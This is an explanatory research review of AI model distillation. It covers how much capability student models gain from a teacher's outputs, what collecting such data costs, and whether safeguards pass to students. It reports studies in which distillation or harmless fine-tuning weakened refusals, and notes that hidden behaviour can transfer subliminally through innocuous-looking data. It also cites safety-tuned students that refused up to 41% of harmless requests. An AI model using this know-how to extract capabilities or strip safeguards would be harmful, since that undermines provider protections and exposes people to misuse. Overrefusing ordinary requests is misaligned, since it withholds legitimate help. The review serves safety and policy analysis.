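Developers have good reason not to disclose distillation, because naming the teacher model may mean admitting to a breach of its provider's terms. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's terms restrict training competing models on its outputs, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic's terms have a similar restriction unless the company gives permission. Much of the detailed record comes from academic teams and developers of small models. Commercial developers of large models have more to lose by disclosing distillation.

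Huang and colleagues called undisclosed distillation widespread. They scored seven attempts to reproduce o1 on how openly the developers had documented them, with 14 of the 100 points for data sources and selection. On data, they gave their own two projects 10 points each and the five projects from other groups, including early reasoning models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, zero. They were grading their rivals, in some cases only weeks after the models appeared. A zero shows only that a developer had not documented its data, and is not evidence of distillation.

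A developer may also train on another model's outputs unintentionally. People have been posting chatbot answers online since late 2022, so a model with recent web pages in its pretraining data has probably learned from some of them. DeepSeek has said this happened with its own data. Such a developer can truthfully deny deliberate distillation even though its model has learned from a competitor's outputs. A model that introduces itself as ChatGPT may also have learned to do so from web pages.

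Even a full list of sources would not show how much each one contributed. Inkling's developers spent a small share of their computing power on other models' outputs, but that share could understate how much the outputs mattered. Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds at a task, and fine-tuning on good examples can get it to that point. The later reinforcement learning may equally have produced most of the final ability. The announcement does not compare Inkling with a version that skipped the initial fine-tuning.

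How much distillation has contributed to the progress of Chinese models in general is also disputed. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason they have narrowed the gap with American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Documents that name a teacher model don't show how much its outputs contributed. Comparing the same student model trained with and without those outputs would measure this directly.

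## Experiments on how much capability a student gains

Several research teams have made such comparisons, mostly in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

### The 2023 imitation study

The first imitators of ChatGPT seemed close to matching it. Vicuna's developers, for example, claimed that their model had about 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) examined such claims by fine-tuning GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) to imitate ChatGPT. The training data, up to 150 million tokens, came from about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT responses in a public research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord.

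About 70 crowdworkers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70% of the students' answers as equal or better. But on tests with fixed answers, which covered factual questions, general knowledge and coding, the students did no better than the LLaMA models without imitation training, and more imitation data sometimes made them worse.

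The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also used one 13% of the time and the most heavily trained student did so 81% of the time, almost as often as ChatGPT did when it answered again. Nearly all the students' answers also had an authoritative tone, and crowdworkers without expertise or much time could easily miss the errors in them. In one example, a student explained a machine-learning algorithm in the same layout as ChatGPT but got the content completely wrong.

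Imitation worked much better when the researchers aimed it at one task. They used ChatGPT to write 6,000 short questions and answers resembling Natural Questions, a test of facts found on Wikipedia, and trained separate students on those. ChatGPT scored 31 on this test:

| Student | Before training | After broad conversations | After 6,000 similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
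| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The larger student made up 7 of the 11 points between itself and ChatGPT. Some of that gain may come from learning to answer in a few words, since Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly helps a model use knowledge it gained in pretraining. The narrow result is still more relevant to misuse, because a misuser often needs only one capability.

Switching to a larger base model helped more than adding imitation data, and the researchers advised open developers to focus on better base models. Over the next two years, developers built much better base models and gained access to reasoning traces. Later experiments therefore combined stronger students with more informative data and found much larger gains.

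### DeepSeek's comparison of distillation and reinforcement learning

In January 2025 DeepSeek released six distilled models alongside R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company made them by fine-tuning open Qwen and Llama models on the same 804,745 examples it had used in R1's training. Of these, 395,285 were mathematics, 211,129 were code, and 177,812 covered general tasks such as writing. The rest were science and logic.

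DeepSeek produced about 600,000 reasoning examples by having an intermediate version of R1 attempt each problem several times and keeping only the correct attempts. Much of the other material came from the data for DeepSeek's earlier V3 model. DeepSeek trained the students for two or three passes over the whole set, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

The table gives their scores on AIME 2024, the school competition described earlier; MATH-500, a set of mostly easier competition problems; GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions; and two programming tests. The scores are percentages, except for the Codeforces rating, which works like a chess rating.

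| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
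| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 | not reported |

Even the smallest student scored higher on AIME than GPT-4o (9.3) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (16.0), neither of which was a reasoning model. It did much worse than both on the science questions, where GPT-4o scored 49.9 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65.0.

The bottom row is the most useful for judging what distillation adds. DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, or over five million attempts in total. It still scored 25.6 points lower than the distilled version on AIME, 17 lower on LiveCodeBench and 7.1 lower on GPQA Diamond.

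A student of this size therefore gained more reasoning ability from a strong teacher's worked answers than from a long run of reinforcement learning. The comparison is limited because the two versions trained on different data and DeepSeek tried only one reinforcement-learning method on this model. DeepSeek also didn't run reinforcement learning on the distilled students, though it expected this to improve them substantially. Javaheri and colleagues later found that distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone.

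Reinforcement learning also works better on larger models. DeepSeek's first attempts, on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, did not meaningfully improve AIME scores, because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. But R1-Zero, which started from DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter base model, scored 77.9 on AIME without any fine-tuning on worked answers, higher than any of the distilled students scored. A developer with a large base model and enough computing power could therefore reach this level without a teacher's traces, while developers of small models had more to gain from them.

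R1-Zero's base model may have picked up some reasoning from chatbot answers on the web. To rule out exposure to reasoning traces, DeepSeek repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before OpenAI announced o1. After reinforcement learning, this model scored 22.3 on AIME, compared with 7.9 for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce some reasoning ability without a teacher, even in a small model, if the model already specialises in mathematics.

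### How few examples can be enough

DeepSeek's students may have needed far fewer than 800,000 examples to get most of their improvement, judging by a smaller experiment from the same month. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning traces and answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% (from 8 to 15 of 30 problems), compared with 60.0% for the teacher.

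The researchers then raised the student's score to 56.7 without more training. Whenever the model tried to stop reasoning, their program blocked the stop and added the word "Wait", which made the model continue and sometimes catch its own mistakes. This gain came from extra computation while the model answered questions, so it should not count as a gain from distillation.

The 1,000 questions came from an initial pool of 59,029. Gemini's answer to each was collected, and filtering removed questions with errors or poor formatting, as well as any that either of two Qwen models could already solve. This left 24,496, from which the 1,000 were sampled across 50 subjects, favouring questions with long traces. A student trained instead on 1,000 examples chosen at random from the cleaned pool scored 36.7. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3, only one problem more than the selected set, and took 394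 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip) instead of seven.

Other teams had trained models of the same size on different amounts of data. Sky-T1 learned from traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early Alibaba reasoning model, and Bespoke-32B learned from R1's:

| Model | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none for reasoning disclosed | not disclosed | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
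| s1, without the "Wait" method | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-32B | R1 | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 32B | R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

With the same number of examples, the student of R1 beat the student of the weaker QwQ by 20 points on AIME. Using 47 times as many examples from R1 added only another 9.3 points, or about three problems. These comparisons are rough because the teams used different questions and training settings, but they suggest that the quality of the teacher and the choice of examples matter more than the number of examples once a developer has a few thousand good ones.

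Only 53.6% of the answers in the s1 training set were correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn the reasoning process. They suggest that the student had already learned to reason from the trillions of tokens in its pretraining data, and that the 1,000 examples only activated this ability. Their results fit that explanation but don't prove it, since a trace that ends in a wrong answer can still contain many correct steps to learn from.

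If they are right, distillation would be hard to prevent, because a thousand queries could pass for ordinary use. But the student would also gain less from it than its scores suggest. A developer might activate the same ability with little delay by using examples from an open model or reinforcement learning.

### What the distillation scaling law predicts

All the students above had already completed pretraining. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tested distillation as a replacement for ordinary pretraining. They trained students from scratch to match a teacher's probabilities, which closed services withhold. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens.

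They measured success by the model's average loss in predicting ordinary text, where lower is better. For a model trained without a teacher, the loss follows a known pattern:

L(N, D) = E + (A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ)ᵞ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became, and the other letters are positive constants that researchers estimate from training runs. Increasing N or D reduces the loss, but each further reduction of the same size requires a larger increase than the last.

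The distillation law predicts the student's loss from the student's size, the number of tokens it trains on, and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. Two teachers of different sizes that predict text equally well should therefore produce equally good students.

A better teacher produces a better student up to a point, after which the student gets worse because it can no longer match the teacher's more complex predictions. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues attribute it to the difference in how well the two models can learn, which depends partly on their sizes. A small student may therefore do better with a weaker teacher, at least when it learns from the teacher's probabilities. Bespoke-32B's lead over Sky-T1 suggests that a 32-billion-parameter model could still benefit from a teacher as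 strong as R1.

According to the law, distillation uses computing power more efficiently than ordinary pretraining under two conditions:

1. The teacher already exists, or its developer will also use it for something else.
2. The student's training stays below a certain amount of computing power or data, which rises with the student's size.

With enough data and computing power, ordinary training does at least as well as distillation, so distillation in pretraining gets a student to a given level sooner but does not raise the level it can eventually reach. A developer that queries another company's model has a teacher without paying to train one. However, the scaling law does not directly apply to such a developer, because it covers neither text-only distillation nor fine-tuning after pretraining.

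### Skills, facts and the student's size

A student that learns a teacher's way of solving problems may still lack much of its knowledge. One rough check is to see how much of the distance between Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1 DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model covered on each test:

| Test | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Distilled student | R1 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
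| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 86% |
| MATH-500 | 84.0 | 94.3 | 97.3 | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 58% |

AIME problems are hard but need only secondary-school mathematics, which was probably covered in the student's pretraining. GPQA Diamond also requires specialist knowledge of biology, chemistry and physics, and the student remained further behind the teacher on it. The distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama model was slightly worse than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen on AIME but better on GPQA, as one would expect if larger models store more facts. These figures are only suggestive, because the two Qwen models had different training before distillation, their scores come from different test procedures, and science questions need reasoning as well as knowledge.

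This pattern fits the 2023 results, in which broad imitation did not add factual knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues argued that a weak base model could match ChatGPT broadly only with an extremely large and varied set of imitation data, much closer to the scale of pretraining. Distillation after pretraining could therefore give a student much of a teacher's skill in mathematics but leave gaps in specialist subjects.

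The part of an answer that a student needs also depends on the task. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to 10,000 prompts, including 3,000 for mathematics and 3,000 for code. The student scored 67.8% on MATH-500 after training on full answers, but only 31.4% when Jiang removed the working and left the final results. Removing the working had almost no effect on the student's score for writing short Python functions, which was 91.5% with full answers. Finished code still shows how to solve the problem, unlike the final number in a mathematics answer.

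The 36-point difference in mathematics does not measure how much the student gained, because Jiang started with a model that could already work through problems, and training on bare results may have taught it to stop doing so. The main comparison is also between students trained on different versions of the answers, so it cannot show how much any of them improved on the original model.

Writing one function is also much simpler than working as an agent, where a model runs programs, reads the errors and revises its plan over many steps. Most of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples contained only one exchange, and DeepSeek warned that this might limit R1 in longer conversations. R1's results suggest that skill in programming competitions is a poor predictor of performance in practical software work. R1 and V3 share a base model, and R1's competition rating on Codeforces was 2029 against V3's 1134,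 but on the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, R1 solved 49.2% and V3 42.0%. The distilled students' large gains on competition problems may therefore not carry over to practical work, and DeepSeek did not report their SWE-bench Verified scores.

### What it costs to collect the data

Anyone who wanted to buy a dataset like DeepSeek's from a closed model's developer could estimate the price as

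cost = n × ℓ × p / a

where n is the number of examples to keep, ℓ their average length in tokens, p the price per token and a the share of answers good enough to keep. DeepSeek's 804,745 examples averaged 5,355 tokens, which makes 4.31 billion tokens. Prices vary widely between models, so suppose that the teacher's provider charges $25 per million tokens of output. If every answer is usable, the cost is

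4,310 million tokens × $25 per million tokens ≈ $108,000

If the buyer has to discard half the answers, it doubles. The same calculation for smaller datasets, with examples of the same length, gives:

| Examples kept | Tokens kept | Cost if all are usable | Cost if half are usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.4 million | $134 | $268 |
| 17,000 | 91 million | $2,276 | $4,552 |
| 804,745 | 4.31 billion | $108,000 | $215,000 |

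At $10 per million tokens, the largest dataset would cost about $43,000 if all the answers were usable. This estimate counts every token as output, though some belong to the questions. The s1 method selects its 1,000 answers from a larger pool, so a team that followed it would have to pay for more than 1,000. Answers to all 59,029 questions would cost about $7,900 at $25 per million tokens. Access to the traces is a larger practical problem than cost. Closed services usually return a summary instead of the full trace, so a team could not simply buy the dataset that DeepSeek generated with its own models.

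Training on the data is cheaper still. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for similar chips, s1's seven GPU-hours of training would cost $14. If training time grows in proportion to the number of examples, training on 800,000 examples would take about 5,400 GPU-hours and cost roughly $11,000. DeepSeek puts the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero at 101,000 GPU-hours, or $202,000, and creating its fine-tuning data at 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000.

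Any company able to pretrain a large model could afford these costs, and individuals could afford the smaller datasets. But such a company could also easily afford $202,000. Distillation saves it some money on reasoning training, but both methods require a strong base model. Neither estimate includes the cost of pretraining, staff time or failed experiments.

### From competition mathematics to dangerous tasks

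Several teams using different teachers have found that training a student on a teacher's traces greatly improves its performance in mathematics. These results are good evidence that capability passes from teacher to student on problems with checkable answers. Dangerous tasks differ from these problems in ways that could make the gain smaller or larger.

DeepSeek could discard wrong solutions automatically because it knew the correct answers. Nobody can check a laboratory procedure this way, so a student trained on a teacher's advice would also learn the teacher's mistakes. The s1 results suggest that a student can learn mathematics from training data with many wrong answers, but one wrong quantity or missing step can make a procedure fail. But reinforcement learning also requires scoring attempts, and DeepSeek found supervised fine-tuning crucial where reliable scoring is difficult. A teacher's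 outputs could be especially valuable for these tasks because the developer has fewer alternatives.

Missing knowledge may be a greater obstacle. A student whose pretraining covered the relevant biology might need only a few examples to reason about it better, as s1 did with mathematics. If pretraining left the biology out, general reasoning traces probably wouldn't supply it, though a large set of answers on that subject might. The 2023 experiment with 6,000 factual questions shows that narrow training can raise a factual score, but its questions were about ordinary Wikipedia topics.

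Another reason for caution is that DeepSeek's largest student had 70 billion parameters, while Inkling has 975 billion. R1-Zero's success suggests that large models depend less on a teacher, although a frontier teacher might still help them with tasks where trial and error rarely succeeds. The students in the 2025 experiments also started with little or no training in long reasoning, so a model that already reasons well would probably gain less from another model's traces than s1 did.

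The experiments also measure scores after training, but the length of the protection window depends on how much time distillation saves. A student that scores 25 points higher than one trained by reinforcement learning could be many months ahead of it, or only a few weeks ahead if its developer could soon have found a better method or started from a larger model. To measure the time saved, a developer would have to train frontier-scale models with and without a teacher's outputs and record when each became as useful as the protected model for a particular harmful task.

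## Experiments on whether safeguards and dangerous knowledge pass to the student

Distillation would add much less risk if the teacher's safeguards passed to the student along with its abilities. Anthropic published no test results with its claim that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" those safeguards.

A student that does not "retain" safeguards may have failed to pick up the teacher's refusals, or it may have lost refusals it learned before distillation. Telling these apart requires comparing the student with both its teacher and the model it was before distillation, which few studies do.

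### What the collected outputs contain

The only direct effect of training on a teacher's answers is to make the student more likely to give those answers, so the student learns to refuse only if some of them are refusals. According to Anthropic, the companies it accused mostly wanted coding, tool use and reasoning. A model rarely refuses to fix a program, and a developer would probably discard any refusal because it contains no solution to learn from.

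The closest direct test is Jahan and Sun's (2025) *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*. They sent 48,000 questions from public medical datasets to Meditron-7B, a medical model, and used only its text answers, as an outside customer would. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 25,000 of the harmless exchanges for about $12. To test safety, they wrote 50 harmful requests in ten categories, including self-harm and drug misuse. The student gave unsafe answers to 86% of them, compared with 66% for the teacher and 46% for the Llama model before fine-tuning.

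After distillation, the student gave 20 more unsafe answers out of 50 than it had before, and ten more than its teacher. The increase from before distillation is the firmer result, because the gap with the teacher is small. The teacher also gave unsafe answers two-thirds of the time, so it had few safeguards to pass on.

Refusals can pass to a student when the training data includes them. DeepSeek's R1 refuses many questions about Chinese politics, and *R1dacted* (2025) tested the six students that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 on 10,030 such prompts. One student identified itself as DeepSeek-R1 while refusing a prompt that mentioned Tiananmen Square. The students began as Qwen and Llama models, so DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples probably included some of R1's refusals.

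### DeepSeek's students before and after distillation

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, compared the largest of these students with both its teacher and the model it started from, Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives the percentage of responses to harmful requests that they counted as safe:

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | Distilled student | R1 (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
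| Requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 |
| Phishing over several messages | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Distillation made Llama less safe on all four tests. On two of them the student was less safe than R1 as well, so it had not simply moved towards its teacher's behaviour. The change varied by subject within the first test, where the student was more than 20 points less safe than Llama on security risks but 11 points safer on hate speech and toxicity.

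Zhou and colleagues also used two automated graders to compare the models' answers to requests that both had answered unsafely, and the graders rated the student's answers as more helpful. In the phishing test, the student's average score for manipulation skill was 1.96 out of 5, compared with 1.61 for Llama.

A Chinese-language study found a much smaller effect, and in places the opposite one. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, work for the telecoms company China Unicom. They gave all six students a set of risky questions and compared them with instruction-tuned models of the same families and sizes:

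| Model | Refused, before (%) | Refused, after (%) | Harmful, before (%) | Harmful, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 59.0 | 59.0 | 15.8 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 64.2 | 60.5 | 7.1 | 3.0 |
| Llama 8B | 60.7 | 59.4 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 63.9 | 59.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 63.7 | 62.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Llama 70B | 52.5 | 55.1 | 6.9 | 3.5 |

Refusals fell slightly in four of the six students, but harmful answers also fell in four. Four students lost between 3.5 and 9.8 points on a separate multiple-choice test of recognising risky content.

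The table's "before" figures for DeepSeek's 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen students come from Alibaba's instruction-trained models. But Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* that DeepSeek built those students on base models, which had not been through instruction training. For those two students, the table compares DeepSeek's fine-tuning with Alibaba's, so it can't show what distillation removed.

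The 70-billion-parameter student did start from an instruction-tuned Llama, but its English and Chinese results conflict. One possible reason is that DeepSeek's training examples included Chinese text, which may have improved Llama's handling of risky questions in Chinese, as the China Unicom team suggests for the smaller Llama student. If so, a student's safety after distillation depends on the languages and subjects its training data covered.

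Li and colleagues tested 32 open models and concluded that simple distillation of reasoning systematically weakens safety. In their most striking result, the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe response from the same Llama student on one adversarial test rose from 7.9% before distillation to 58.6% after. But they counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning trace or the final answer was harmful, and the original Llama writes no separate trace, so some of the rise may come from harmful traces that ended in acceptable answers. Two other students, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, resisted this type of attack better after distillation, which fits poorly with the conclusion that the weakening is systematic.

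When DeepSeek's student models do refuse, their refusals can be fragile. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that on some prompts, the first sentence of the reasoning trace determined whether the 8-billion-parameter Llama student would refuse. In the smaller of the two gpt-oss models, the decision developed more gradually over the trace.

Savani and colleagues also claimed, on weaker evidence, that distilled models often do not inherit safe behaviour. Their only source was a Wired article about DeepSeek's chatbot. According to the China Unicom paper, researchers from a Cisco subsidiary and the University of Pennsylvania ran the underlying test by giving R1 50 harmful prompts, and it complied with every one. This result is evidence about R1's safeguards but not about inheritance, because the test included no teacher whose safeguards R1 could have inherited.

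### How harmless training weakens refusals

Zhou and colleagues suspect that the Llama student lost its refusals because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken them, as Qi and colleagues reported in 2023. If so, distillation does the same damage as any other fine-tuning, and the choice of teacher matters little.

A newer experiment supports this. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, trained three small models on Dolly, a public set of about 15,000 harmless instructions with reference answers. In one version they simply fine-tuned each model on the answers. In the other they also trained it to match the token probabilities of a larger, safety-trained model from the same family. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on two standard tests:

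| Student | Test | Before | After plain fine-tuning | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Llama 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |
| Qwen 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 |

Both kinds of training weakened every model on both tests, so distilling from a safety-trained teacher did not prevent the loss. Distillation did more damage than plain fine-tuning in three of the six rows and slightly less in the other three.

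The size of the loss depended heavily on formatting. The figures above come from training in the usual chat format, which marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. When Budathoki and colleagues removed those markers during distillation, Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench was 19.2% instead of 51.4%, and Qwen's stayed close to its starting point on both tests. The models also improved less at following instructions. A formatting choice that a developer made for other reasons could therefore change how many of its refusals a student loses.

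Adding refusals to the training data can also fail to make a student safer. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected o1-mini's responses to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned three open models on them. They wanted to make the students safer but had predicted that the training might do the opposite. On a separate set of harmful prompts, o1-mini gave unsafe answers to 3.1%. Gemma 2B's rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% after training, and Qwen 8B's rose from 5.7% to 8.3%. Llama 8B's rose from 12.5% to 13.9%, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

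The researchers attributed most of the damage to forgetting, in which narrow new training erased some of what the students had already learned. They attributed some of it to the third of o1-mini's responses that a grading model classed as borderline. In these, o1-mini discussed a sensitive subject carefully, for example by giving the history of a controversy or steering a role-play away from harm. A small student could learn from them to engage with the subject without learning where to stop. Removing these examples reduced the damage and made two of the models safer than before, although all three remained worse at school mathematics.

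Training on a teacher's reasoning about safety has a similar weakness. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that some distilled traces meant to teach safe behaviour never identified the request as harmful, and others were inconsistent about whether to comply. Discarding every trace with a risky pattern would have left only 6.6% of the data. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that students trained on a stronger model's safety reasoning learned its patterns but could still retain unsafe behaviour from their base models.

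These experiments support a modest version of Anthropic's claim. Training on ordinary outputs usually weakens a student's refusals, by an amount that ranges from almost nothing to a great deal. Nearly all the students had between 2 and 70 billion parameters, and none of the studies used Claude as the teacher.

### Why tamper resistance cannot pass through text

A developer who collects a teacher model's answers can observe its refusals but not its tamper resistance, which describes how the model's weights would change under further training. The answers contain no information about how the model would behave after someone fine-tuned it.

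A model with just two weights illustrates the difference. Suppose its output is the product a × b, where 0 means that it can't do a harmful task and 1 means that it can. An attacker uses ordinary gradient descent to reduce the error ½(ab − 1)², so each step adds η(1 − ab)b to a and η(1 − ab)a to b, where η is the step size. With η = 0.04, one step has these effects on two models that start with the same output:

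| | Starting weights | Output before | Weights after one step | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily tampered with | a = 0, b = 5 | 0 | a = 0.2, b = 5 | 1 |
| Resistant | a = 0, b = 0.1 | 0 | a = 0.004, b = 0.1 | 0.0004 |

Before the attack, nobody could tell the two models apart by querying them. A student trained to output 0 might end up with either set of weights, depending mostly on its initial weights.

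Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, produced the same effect in real language models, using Korean as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained one model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. The experiment then had two stages:

1. They trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's token probabilities on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically.
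2. They fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps and tracked how fast each one learned it.

The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. The researchers repeated the experiment with arithmetic, treating multiplication and division as the forbidden skills, and got the same result. Matching a resistant model's outputs had hidden the unwanted ability without making it hard to restore. These students also learned from the teacher's full probabilities, which contain more information than text. A developer with only a closed model's answers would therefore have even less chance of copying its tamper resistance.

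### When dangerous knowledge passes and when it does not

Lee and colleagues also trained a third model, from random weights, to match the English-only one. It learned Korean about as slowly as its teacher. A student can therefore end up resistant if it starts with no knowledge and its teacher's outputs never reveal the dangerous material. Like the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data, it is resistant because it lacks the knowledge.

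Distillation can leave knowledge out of the student even when the teacher still has it. Unlearning methods usually only suppress a model's knowledge, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. Lee and colleagues applied three of these methods to the bilingual model, then trained new students, again from random starting weights, on the suppressed model's probabilities. The students learned the English but little of the Korean, and they were much harder to retrain than their teachers. In some cases they were close to a model that had never been trained on Korean. In arithmetic, the results were weaker for one method, which had also damaged the teacher's addition and subtraction.

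Training a student from random weights takes nearly as much computing power as pretraining, so the researchers tried a less demanding method called UNDO. It partly scrambles the suppressed model's weights, then repairs them by distillation. In the language and arithmetic experiments, the strongest setting made the model as robust as one retrained on filtered data, with 60–80% of the computing power. They also tried UNDO on Gemma 2B, to remove the knowledge in multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons and hacking. This model also became harder to retrain, but it scored 4.88% lower on a general knowledge test, and other methods had a similar trade-off.

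In apparent contrast to the first study, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that open models can gain harmful capability from training on the outputs of well-safeguarded models.

Both results can be true because the students started with different knowledge. Lee and colleagues' fresh students had no knowledge of Korean, and a teacher that suppressed its Korean gave them very little to learn from. An open-weight model has usually been pretrained on a large amount of science, so further training can make it more capable without supplying missing facts, by improving how it uses the facts it has. The thousand examples in the s1 experiment may have done this for mathematics.

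A company that distils a closed model nearly always starts from a pretrained student, so its position is closer to the second case. The teacher's refusals then offer limited protection, because they restrict what the teacher will write but can't remove what the student already knows. Filtering the student's pretraining data should leave less for distillation to build on, but only the student's developer can do this.

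Information can also pass from teacher to student without appearing in the training text, though only in special circumstances. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. In one of their experiments, a teacher told to be obsessed with cats continued number sequences, and a student fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes expressed a fondness for cats too, though its data never mentioned them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

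Subliminal learning depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. A closed model and an outside developer's student normally have different base models, so Claude's refusals, or any hidden flaws, should not reach a Kimi or Qwen model this way. The effect is more relevant when a developer fine-tunes an open model on the outputs of another version of the same model. If someone has removed that version's safeguards, it could pass on some of its behaviour through harmless-looking data.

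Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. One 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues did not measure how the transfer grows as the teacher becomes less safe.

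### Refusal training added by the student's developer

One objection to Anthropic's claim is that a student's developer can add its own safeguards. The China Unicom team trained R1 and its six students on about 50,000 examples that mixed safety instructions with reasoning problems, and reported safer answers with no notable loss of reasoning ability. Distillation can also help add safeguards. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes several published methods for restoring refusals in reasoning models, including SafeChain, which trains on safety reasoning written by a stronger model.

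Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it less useful. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-tuned versions of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. Both refused harmful requests more often, but their refusal rate on harmless ones rose from 1.6% to 36.4% in one version and 41.2% in the other. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that ordinary safety fine-tuning lowered the reasoning scores of s1.1-7B, another small reasoning model. Adapting the safety examples to the model's own writing style avoided most of that loss. A careful developer can therefore have a student that reasons well and usually refuses harmful requests, so missing refusals are partly the developer's choice and not only a result of distillation.

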